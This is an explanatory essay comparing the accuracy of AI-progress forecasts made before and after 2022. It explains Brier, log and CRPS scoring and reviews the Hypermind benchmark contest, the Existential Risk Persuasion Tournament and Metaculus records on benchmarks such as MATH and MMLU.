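# How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been since 2022, compared with earlier ones?

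## What is compared and how forecast error is scored

A forecast of AI progress is a claim about artificial intelligence, tied to a date, that people can later check. It might predict the best score any system will reach on a fixed test by a certain day, the year a machine will first win a certain contest, or the revenue of companies that sell AI. AI researchers, professional forecasters and interested amateurs have made thousands of these forecasts in prize tournaments, on public websites, in surveys and in written scenarios. Many have now come due, so it is possible to compare the accuracy of forecasts made since 2022 with that of earlier ones.

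One forecast from the earlier period gives an idea of the size of the misses. In 2022 a group of practised forecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by July 2025. AI reached that level that month. The figure comes from *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of its tournament on long-term risks to humanity.

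One miss is weak evidence about forecasters' accuracy, since an event with a true probability of 2.3% still happens about once in 43 tries. If forecasters responded to the miss by raising their expectations, their errors may have shrunk, or they may now overestimate progress by as much as they once underestimated it. To tell which happened, we need to choose carefully which forecasts to compare and how to measure error.

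### Which forecasts count, and where the line falls

The comparison can include only resolved questions, meaning those whose outcomes are known and have been judged by rules set in advance. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 had known outcomes when the Forecasting Research Institute scored it. Forecasts about the far future, which often draw the most attention, mostly remain unscored. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends tracking accuracy on milestones six to 24 months away. It cites as a precedent a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Regular scoring in that tournament identified people and methods that did much better than the baselines.

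The best of those people became known as superforecasters, whom organisers choose for their proven accuracy in earlier tournaments. They gave the 2.3% forecast on the Olympiad. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at about 1.5% of a group of volunteers, and points out that tournament questions are much tidier than most real-world problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes their record as accuracy "over short time horizons", and a record on questions a few months out is only indirect evidence of how well they can forecast a technology three years out.

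Forecasts made up to the end of 2022 count as earlier, and those made from 2023 on count as later. One practical reason for this cutoff is that the tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and after that almost everyone forecasting AI progress would have known what large language models could do. Forecasts are sorted by when they were made, so the Olympiad estimate is an earlier forecast although the answer came in 2025. A single question can supply both earlier and later forecasts if it is on a website where people revise their numbers for years. The cutoff is rough, because test scores jumped during 2022 and a forecaster writing in October of that year knew things that one writing in June did not.

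A harder problem is the horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. The Olympiad forecast had a horizon of nearly three years. By early December 2026, a forecast from the summer of 2022 could have resolved even if its horizon was more than four years, but one from December 2025 could have resolved only if its horizon was a year or less. The later record therefore has a larger share of short-horizon forecasts, which usually have smaller errors. A drop in error between the two periods means little unless the forecasts being compared have the same horizon.

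### Scoring a probability

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. The 2.3% forecast on the Olympiad scores (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. According to Metaculus, a public forecasting website, perfect foresight scores 0, always answering 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random averages 0.33.

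The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. An answer of 2.3% on the Olympiad scores −3.77, an answer of 50% would have scored −0.69, and certainty in the right outcome scores 0, the best possible score. Statisticians often drop the minus sign, which makes lower scores better. The log score is much harsher on confident mistakes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. If the event happens, the bolder forecaster gains about 0.009, and if it doesn't, the bolder forecaster loses an extra 2.3.

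Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. A rule that scored forecasts by the probability given to the outcome that occurred would not be proper. Metaculus works through the example of forecasting whether a fair die will show a six. Under this probability rule, the honest answer of 17% averages 0.72 and an insincere 5% averages 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, the honest answer averages −0.45, which is better than the −0.54 for the insincere one.

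Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose 99 of 100 questions resolve yes. A forecaster who said 99.9% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0100, slightly better than the 0.0103 of one who said 97%. On the log score the second forecaster leads, with −0.065 against −0.070, because the log score penalizes the first so heavily for the one question that resolved no. When an evaluation finds that one group beat another by a small margin, the result may depend on which score was used.

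Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions were. If an event has true probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), an identity that *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) derives in a more general form. The first term measures the forecaster's error, while the second depends only on how uncertain the event is, so skill can't reduce it. Someone who correctly gives events a 30% chance will average 0.21, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Someone who correctly gives other events a 5% chance will average about 0.05 without being a better forecaster. A lower Brier score in the later period could therefore mean that question writers had started asking about more predictable events. The safest comparisons score different people, or a simple rule, on the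 same questions.

### Scoring a quantity

Many forecasting questions about AI have a numerical answer, very often the top score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks used to score AI systems. A careful forecaster answers with a probability distribution, giving a median and how likely higher and lower values are.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts that give a probability distribution over a numerical outcome. For every possible value x, the distribution implies a probability that the outcome will be x or less. Each of these probabilities is a yes-or-no forecast with its own Brier score, and the CRPS adds up those scores across the range of values. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a single number with no spread, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome. For example, if a benchmark result turns out to be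 80%, a forecast of exactly 70% scores 10 points. A forecast that treats 60% and 80% as equally likely scores 5, because it put half its probability on the actual result.

Metaculus rescales each question's range to run from 0 to 1, so that the CRPS becomes an average of Brier scores and can be compared with them. The score therefore depends on the limits the question writer chose. A CRPS of 5 percentage points becomes 0.05 if the range was 0 to 100%, and 0.10 if it was 50 to 100%.

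A simpler check is the percentile at which the true value fell in the forecaster's distribution. If a forecaster put 90% of the probability below 80% accuracy and the result was exactly 80%, the outcome sits at the 90th percentile. For a forecaster without bias and with the right amount of confidence, percentiles over many questions spread evenly from 0 to 100. If ten benchmark results all land above the 90th percentile, the forecaster underpredicted. If five land below the 5th and five above the 95th, the forecaster's distributions are far too narrow but not biased in either direction. The CRPS alone would not distinguish these two records.

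Evaluators must also choose which forecast to score when people can revise. Metaculus averages scores over the life of a question, weighting each forecast by how long it stood. If the first forecast stands for one day and its replacement for two, the weights are one third and two thirds. This rewards early accuracy, but it mixes long horizons with short ones, so a good forecast a year out and quick corrections near the end can produce the same average. Scoring only the forecasts that stand at one moment avoids this mixing but uses less of the data.

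### Which way, and by how much

A Brier score does not show whether a forecast was too high or too low. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) explains that a probability that is too high by some amount gets the same expected score as one that is too low by the same amount. Determining whether forecasters have shifted from predicting too little progress to predicting too much therefore requires two further quantities.

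Signed error is the forecast minus the outcome. If forecasters expect a benchmark to reach 60% and it reaches 70%, the signed error is −10 points, and they have underpredicted. A positive error means overprediction, which for AI capabilities means expecting faster progress than occurred. If a forecast is a full distribution, its median is used. Bias is the average signed error. Total error is the size of the misses regardless of direction, and is commonly computed in two ways. Mean absolute error averages the sizes of the misses, while mean squared error averages their squares and so counts one large miss more heavily than several small ones that add up to the same total.

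Bias and total error have an exact connection. Write each error as the average error plus its deviation from that average, square it, and average over all the questions. The cross term disappears, because deviations from an average always sum to zero, and what remains is

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the errors.

The first part of the error is the bias that all the forecasts share, and the second is the spread of individual errors around that bias. In a hypothetical example, earlier forecasters missed three benchmarks by −10 points each, and later forecasters could have any of three different records.

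| Record | Errors (points) | Bias | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Bias² + variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | −10, −10, −10 | −10 | 10 | 100 | 100 + 0 |
| Later, errors shrink | −4, −2, 0 | −2 | 2 | 6.7 | 4 + 2.7 |
| Later, sign flips | +10, +10, +10 | +10 | 10 | 100 | 100 + 0 |
| Later, errors scatter | −15, 0, +15 | 0 | 10 | 150 | 0 + 150 |

Only the forecasters in the second row have become more accurate. Those in the third row now overpredict by as much as they used to underpredict, so a reader told only that underprediction has ended would mistake the change for an improvement. The scattered record is the easiest to misjudge because its forecasts are right on average, but the typical miss is as large as before and the mean squared error is 50% larger.

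People who use forecasts can in principle correct for a steady lean, but not for scatter. If they knew that forecasters always came in ten points low, they could add ten points. But it is hard to tell whether a lean is steady, and for AI it is harder than the number of questions suggests. One strong new model can raise the scores on several benchmarks in the same month, so three errors of −10 may be one surprise counted three times. The bias of a single year, even over a dozen benchmarks, may therefore come more from what happened that year than from a steady lean among forecasters.

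Errors in points also ignore how much there was to forecast. Missing by five points on a benchmark that moved by six is a poor showing, and missing by five on one that moved by fifty is a good one. The share of the gain forecast corrects for this:

(forecast − starting value) ÷ (outcome − starting value).

The share of progress foreseen is the forecast gain divided by the actual gain. If a benchmark stood at 40%, forecasters predicted 55%, and it reached 80%, the share is 15 ÷ 40, or 0.38. A share below 1 is an underprediction, and a share above 1 is an overprediction. The measure is unreliable when the actual gain is very small. If a benchmark rose from 88% to 89% against a forecast of 92%, the share is 4, even though the forecast missed by only three points. A few such cases can dominate an average, so it is safer to use the median, or to divide the total forecast gain by the total actual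 gain.

Forecasts are also compared with two simple rules. The no-change forecast assumes that today's value will persist, so its share of the gain is always 0. Trend extrapolation assumes that the recent trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute scored its participants against both. These rules help when comparing periods because they adjust for difficulty. If both the forecasters and the simple rules did much better in the later period, that period was easier to forecast, and the forecasters may have learned nothing.

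### Why points near the ends of the scale are not equal steps

Extrapolating trends is difficult on benchmarks because scores cannot exceed 100%. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, which an AI researcher wrote in the summer of 2022, includes a forecast for MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. Scores had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, and a straight line gave 85.1% for the end of June 2023. The forecast was 71%, based on a guess that progress would slow to about 60% of its earlier rate, because large early gains on other benchmarks had usually given way to slower ones.

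Some of that slowing reflects the percentage scale more than the technology. Moving from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the remaining mistakes. Moving from 90% to 95% removes half of them, and usually the harder half. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned this into a formula by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

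C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a slope that depends on how varied the tasks are, and σ the S-curve, which is flat near 0% and 100% and steepest at 50%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. They fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found that the capability of the leading models had risen in roughly a straight line over time.

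Converting scores to log-odds undoes the curve. The log-odds of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), which equals α(C − D) under the formula, so equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in capability. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the log-odds, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, nearly four times as much. If the odds of a correct answer quadruple each year, a benchmark score goes from 50% to 80%, then 94%, then 98.5%. The yearly gains shrink from 30 points to 14 and then 4, even though capability grows at a steady rate. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices adjusted for quality, also fits its scores on the log-odds scale, in a setting where benchmarks saturate and drop out of use.

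If a benchmark already stands at 90%, a forecast can be at most ten points too low unless it predicts a decline. So if later questions concerned benchmarks nearer their ceilings than earlier ones did, errors in percentage points would fall without any gain in forecasting skill. The share of the gain that forecasters foresaw also depends on the scale. If a benchmark rose from 50% to 95% and the forecast was 80%, forecasters foresaw 30 of the 45 points gained, or two thirds, but only 1.39 of the 2.94 gained in log-odds, a little under half.

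Log-odds also have weaknesses. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite value. On a test of 50 problems, one extra correct answer moves a system from 96% to 98%, a gain of 0.71 in log-odds, which is about the same as going from 50% to 67%, so chance has a large effect on high scores. The lowest and highest realistic scores may also not be 0% and 100%. Guessing on questions with four options gives 25%, as Ho and colleagues point out, and errors in the answer key can keep even a flawless system below 100%. A score of 40% on a four-option test is only a fifth of the way from guessing to full marks, so its log-odds should be those of 20%. The approach also assumes that one number captures capability, which Ho and colleagues grant is untrue. By their formula, Claude models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse on one built around images. Errors in percentage points are easier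 to interpret, and conclusions that hold on both scales deserve more trust than those that hold on only one.

### Milestones that come early

Forecasts of when something will happen can look too late if they are scored early, because only the events that came soonest have resolved. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster names 2030 as the most likely year for each of ten AI milestones and gives each a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. Suppose the milestones then arrive in 2025, 2026, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2034 and 2035. The dates average 2030, and two of the ten fall by the end of 2026, so the forecaster has no bias. But someone who checks the record at the end of 2026 finds only the first two milestones resolved, five and four years ahead of the forecast, so the forecaster seems to have put AI progress 4.5 years too late. At the end of 2030, with six milestones resolved,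 the apparent error is two years, and it reaches zero only in 2035.

Early-resolution bias makes forecasters look as if they underpredict progress. Questions about events that come sooner than expected resolve as soon as the events happen, while questions about events that take longer than expected stay open, so the resolved questions include too many early arrivals. The bias is strongest soon after the forecasts are made.

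The solution is to score all ten questions on the same day, by whether each event had happened by the end of 2026. Two had and eight had not, which matches the 20% forecasts, and the Brier score over all ten is 0.16. That is the best expected score for ten events that each have a 20% chance. Scoring only the two events that happened would give 0.64, which is far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

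Metaculus handles a related problem within single questions. A question such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve yes on any day but no only at the end, so forecasters could gain by answering close to 100% at first and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore gives a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date. This removes the incentive to inflate early forecasts, but it doesn't address sets of questions in which those about events that happened early have resolved and the rest are still open.

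Questions with a fixed date mostly avoid this problem. A question about the best MATH score on 30 June 2024 resolves on that day whether the score is high or low, so a set of such questions isn't biased towards fast progress. The Olympiad question asked for a year, and it resolved in 2025 only because the event happened then. The 2.3% forecast can be scored fairly because it is a probability for a stated date, but it should be scored together with the other milestones to which the same forecasters gave low odds by that date, including those that haven't happened yet.

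## The paid tournaments of 2021 and 2022

Two contests produced most of the scored forecasts about AI that date from before ChatGPT. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned the first in August 2021 and paid forecasters to predict how well future AI systems would score on four benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the second, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022, and asked about AI alongside pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. Participants in both gave probability distributions, so we can tell how unlikely they considered the actual results as well as how far off they were.

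All of these count as earlier forecasts, but most of the 2022 answers, unlike those from 2021, came after a very large jump in one benchmark on 30 June 2022.

### Four benchmarks on Hypermind

Steinhardt ran his contest on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money under a proper scoring rule. They predicted the best score any system would reach on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four dates, with larger payouts for the later ones. Entries stayed open until the end of September 2021, so the first forecast date was nine to ten months away.

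MATH and MMLU test language models. MATH consists of problems from contests for strong high-school students. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it, according to a 2023 review of the forecasting contest by the grant-maker Ajeya Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what a person is doing with an object in a short video. The fourth benchmark, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measures how often a system correctly names the object in a small photograph after an attacker has altered the image slightly to fool it.

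| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result | Signed error | Place of the result in the forecast distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 points | Above the 95th percentile |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 points | Above the 95th percentile |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Negative | Upper tail, within the plausible range |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Positive | Lower tail, within the plausible range |

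Forecasters underpredicted three benchmarks and overpredicted one. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they answered. They expected it to rise by 5.8 points and it rose by 43.4, so they forecast 13% of the actual gain. On MMLU, where the best score was 44%, they forecast 56% of the gain. Measured in log-odds, the MATH figure rises to 26% and the MMLU figure hardly changes. Metaculus said it opened its own version of the MMLU question, *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, because the 2022 result was well outside the forecasters' intervals.

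The forecasters overpredicted progress on the one benchmark that measured robustness, meaning resistance to deliberate attack, and underpredicted it on the three that measured what systems can do under normal conditions. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, but the results suggest that the forecasters weren't pessimistic about machine learning in general.

The size of the MATH error is a poor guide to the forecasters' skill, because it depended on a single day. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been a modest overprediction. The forecasters still underestimated the pace of progress, since they forecast just over 50% for June 2025. The level they expected after almost four years arrived after ten months.

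The forecasters also had reasons to expect slow progress. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had said that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. But a jump of this size had a precedent on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication. A forecaster who also looked at how scores on other new benchmarks had changed after release would have given high scores more probability.

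Part of the miss may be due to Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide a distribution people could enter and so pushed them towards overconfidence. One contestant later estimated a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but he thought it very unlikely that the limit had mattered for MATH. A separate forecast supports him on MATH. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026 using software without such a limit. The 50.3% reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their distribution for 2026, so they too had thought a score that high was probably more than four years away.

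There is no comparable record of what AI researchers expected in 2021, because they registered no forecasts that anyone could score. Steinhardt wrote at the time that the crowd's forecasts for MATH seemed aggressive to him, and he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. He inferred that the typical researcher would have missed by more than the Hypermind crowd. That is plausible, but it rests on one person's impression of his field.

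### The second year

On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores on 30 June 2023, as probability distributions. They included the 71% for MATH mentioned above. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, the latter by OpenAI's GPT-4. These fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, so his forecast was slightly too high for MATH and somewhat too low for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd expected a little more progress than he did on the same date, and he judged its forecasts slightly better than his own.

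Hypermind's forecasters had a mixed second year. On MATH, the result fell inside their distribution, which was narrower than Steinhardt's, so they beat him. On MMLU, their median in mid-July 2022 was 72.5%, only five points above the existing record. The result was again far outside their range, and they predicted about a quarter of the gain. Four weeks before the question closed on 14 August, Steinhardt said publicly that 72.5% looked too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models should already give 74.2%.

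He was forecasting eleven and a half months ahead, further than the first Hypermind forecasts, so a shorter horizon can't explain why his errors were so much smaller than theirs. A more likely explanation is that Minerva had changed what people thought possible. If so, some forecasters had corrected their expectations four months before ChatGPT appeared, and a comparison that groups together all forecasts up to the end of 2022 will hide that improvement.

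Two results are thin evidence of calibration, though. A forecaster whose distributions are much too wide will also see most outcomes land near the middle. The MATH result also depended on the contest's rules. The paper that reported the 69.6% score included another method that scored about ten points higher, but that method's training data broke the rules. If the rules had allowed it, the 71% forecast would have been several points too low instead of slightly too high.

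*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes from this experiment that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress, and Cotra interprets it similarly. The claim about superforecasters has decent support. The claim that researchers improved is based on comparing Steinhardt's 2022 forecasts, and those of a few AI experts in the persuasion tournament, with informal impressions from 2021. People who agree to record numerical forecasts may also be better forecasters than those who don't, so part of the apparent improvement could be due to who took part.

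Steinhardt scored the forecasts for 2022 and 2023. No one appears to have published scores for 2024 and 2025, and the 2026 review dates the experiment from 2021 to 2023. In 2022, Metaculus opened two questions to match Hypermind's, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (47 forecasters) and *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (60 forecasters). Both closed on 29 June 2025, and the site still listed them as awaiting resolution that autumn. Hypermind needed the outcomes to divide the rest of the prize money, so private scores may exist.

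One of the unscored forecasts can still be checked. In 2021, Hypermind forecasters predicted that the record on the MATH benchmark would be just over 50% in June 2025. The record had already reached 69.6% in 2023, so the forecast was too low by well over ten points.

### How the persuasion tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views on catastrophic risk could persuade each other, and whether people who were accurate on near-term questions tended to hold particular views about the distant future. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the tournament (XPT), according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a 2023 post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The experts included AI specialists, general existential-risk researchers, and people from other fields such as nuclear weapons and biology.

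Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts and revised their forecasts after discussion. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament's forecasts, reports that there were 59 questions and that participants typically spent dozens of hours on them. Many questions covered several dates, which presumably explains the institute's count of 172.

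The prizes rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The outcomes of questions about the far future won't be known soon enough to award prizes, so for these the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what others will forecast. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's mind much, despite four months of discussion and prizes for good arguments.

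### What forecasters gave to four AI outcomes

By mid-2025, Forecasting Research Institute staff could score 38 items, and the institute's summary gives figures for four about AI progress. Three are forecasts for 2024, a little over two years after forecasting closed, on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth is the Olympiad gold medal.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts | Implied percentile, superforecasters | Implied percentile, AI experts |
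| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 91st | 79th |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 93rd | 75th |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 80th | 57th |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 98th | 91st |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | | |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes these figures as the probabilities that each group assigned to the outcomes achieved. The chance of any exact benchmark score is close to zero, so a figure like 21.4% must refer to a range, probably all scores at least as high as the actual one. For the Olympiad, the figure is probably the chance that AI would have won gold by then. If so, subtracting the probability from 100 gives the approximate percentile of the outcome, which is shown in the last two columns of the table.

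An unbiased and calibrated forecaster would give "at least this high" an average probability of 50% over many questions, so the experts' average of 24.6% should be compared with 50%, not 100%. The AI experts' probabilities were close to that level on QuALITY and somewhat too low on MATH and MMLU. The superforecasters' probabilities were clearly too low on all three, although a 90% interval would still have covered the MATH and MMLU results.

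The tournament's timing affected its forecasts for MATH. In the first round, superforecasters gave 55% as their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024, around the time Minerva scored 50.3%. Many had probably not yet taken that result into account, or had run out of time to do so. By the end of the tournament, they had raised their forecasts. The AI experts' median for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as the 80.7% Steinhardt had given in July. Without Minerva, both groups would presumably have missed by far more.

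Early-resolution bias affects only one of the four results, the Olympiad. Without that result, the averages rise to 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts, both still well below 50%.

Another of the tournament's milestone questions, on when a single AI system would first meet four demanding criteria, was still open in July 2025. One criterion was passing a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose the system as an AI. The superforecasters' median answer was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046, and in both groups the 5th percentile was 2029 or later. Each group had therefore given at least a 95% chance that the question would still be open in July 2025, and a fair score would count that forecast as well as the one on the Olympiad.

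### Computing costs and training efficiency

The tournament also asked about the inputs to AI progress. Question 46 asked how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Question 47 asked about the lowest price of a billion calculations per second on a widely used processor. Question 48 asked how much more efficiently systems could be trained to classify ImageNet photographs than AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. The institute mentions "other AI progress indicators" among its 38 resolved items, but gives no figures for these three in its summary.

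The spending forecasts, at least, can be roughly checked. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest experiment up to the end of 2024 was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million, according to Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that the largest training run had already cost about $60 million in 2023. If that estimate is right, the superforecasters were too low by at least $25 million, and the experts were right only if nobody spent more during 2024. The expert figure includes people from outside AI because very few AI specialists answered the question.

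Participants expected this slow growth to last. The superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 to 2050 imply that spending would rise by 6% to 11% a year, and the experts' forecasts imply 6% to 20%. Epoch's estimate from past data was 34% to 91% a year. Cotra notes that both groups expected the largest training run in 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. A reader of her post looked up the tournament's charts and found that the experts had started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. If that is right, discussion made the experts less accurate on this question, because later spending has been closer to their initial forecasts.

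Their arguments were defensible on the evidence of 2022. One team wrote that training costs had stayed at about $10 million for several years. Another calculated that the earlier trend implied a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion for the largest experiment of 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. Extending that trend to 2024 gave $200 billion, more than the entire budget of the largest companies. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, and to DeepMind research suggesting that language models were running short of training text, so that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Those who made higher forecasts cited competition between rich companies. Many participants expected a plateau because costs had recently fallen below the trend.

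The forecasters were again cautious about training efficiency. A published list had shown efficiency on ImageNet improving 44-fold by May 2019, or by a factor of roughly 1.7 a year. The superforecasters' answers for 2024 to 2030 imply yearly factors of 1.2 to 1.6 and the experts' imply 1.4 to 1.7, nearly all below the historical trend. But the list had not changed since 2019, and one team found that OpenAI's page for new entries had attracted none. Without newer measurements, the forecasts can't be usefully scored.

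### Simple rules and the median forecast

Over all 38 items, individual participants did not beat either the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that moved slowly along their trends. If an event has a true chance of 2% and doesn't occur, a forecaster who said 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004, and a rule that says 0% gets a perfect 0. The rule scores worse only in the two cases out of 100 where the event happens, so a careful forecaster will usually do worse than the rule over a few uneventful years.

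This makes the comparison uninformative about AI in particular. A no-change forecast in October 2022 would have put the MATH record at about 50% for 2024, but the record had reached 69.6% by the middle of 2023. The AI experts' median forecast of 80% was better. Trend extrapolation is harder to apply because the result depends on where the line starts. At the pace of 2.9 points a month that Steinhardt calculated in the summer of 2022, a straight line from 50.3% passes 100% before the end of 2023, so the forecast depends mostly on a judgment about how the line bends near the ceiling.

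The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, though it did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median partly cancels individual errors in opposite directions, but it doesn't remove an error that most people share. Most participants shared an error on the AI questions, so adding more participants of the same kind would have made the median steadier without moving it closer to what happened.

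The most and least accurate groups of participants in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, about the gap between the 50th and the 3rd percentile. Expertise and forecasting practice both seem to have helped, but neither clearly helped more than the other on questions two years out.

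The picture of experts beating superforecasters on AI also needs the climate results beside it. There the tournament's participants erred in the other direction.

| Item for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Climate experts' median | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air | 0.32 million tonnes a year | 0.60 million tonnes a year | 0.01 million tonnes a year |

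Both groups expected cheaper hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got, which counts against the idea that forecasting tournaments attract people who doubt all technological change. The specialists in both AI and climate expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate experts less accurate. The AI experts may have known more about language models. The results are also compatible with the AI experts only sharing the optimism that specialists often have about their own subject, at a time when that optimism happened to be right.

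The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views of long-term risk deserved more trust. Participants' accuracy on the 38 items was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk, so the scores so far give no reason to trust one side over the other.

### How much four AI results can support

All four AI results came in above both groups' median forecasts, but the results are far from independent. The same few advances in language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and the methods behind the Olympiad result grew out of the same line of work. If the four were independent and the forecasters unbiased, all four would land above the median one time in 16, which would be some evidence of bias. If one underlying surprise drove them all, the superforecasters saw a single event to which they had given a chance of somewhere around one in ten, and that happens to good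 forecasters fairly often.

The Hypermind contest strengthens the case less than a contest on different benchmarks would, because both contests included MATH and MMLU. Across the two contests, the direction of the forecast error is known for six separate AI outcomes. Forecasters underpredicted five and overpredicted one. Two of the five were MATH and MMLU, where scores rose because of Minerva or GPT-4.

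The tournament also had few AI experts. Hadshar counts five and nine of them on two of the long-range AI questions, against 27 to 34 superforecasters. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, one or two people with different views could have shifted the expert figures by several points. The experts' lead on all four AI items is therefore good evidence that this small group did better on these outcomes, but it only weakly supports the broader claim that AI experts generally forecast AI better than superforecasters do.

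The four items show the direction and rough size of the error among paid forecasters who thought hard about the questions. The superforecasters missed by a lot on three of the four, and their spending forecast for 2024 was probably also too low. We can't tell from these items whether the error was persistent or bad luck on one occasion, because the tournament never repeated its questions with the same people after the surprises. Answering that requires forecasts by many people, on many questions, over several years.

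## The record of AI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, founded in 2015, has asked far more AI questions than the paid tournaments, which each put a short list to a limited group. Anyone can register, make forecasts and revise them. The site keeps the history of its pooled forecasts, so analysts can look up what the crowd predicted on a given day. Between 2021 and 2023, several people used that history to score the forecasts on AI questions.

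### How Metaculus pools and scores forecasts

Each question on Metaculus shows a Community Prediction, which is a median of users' current forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. In an example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the Community Prediction is 60%. If the person at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%. A few people can't move a median far, whether their forecasts are wild or unusually good.

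For years the site also computed a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with strong records. It then extremised the result, which means pushing it away from 50%, because crowds tend to be too timid. Across all topics this made almost no difference. On questions that resolved in 2021, the weighted version had a Brier score of 0.107 and the plain median 0.108. On AI questions the gap was much larger. Metaculus retired the weighted version in November 2024, so a comparison that runs up to the present has to use the plain median.

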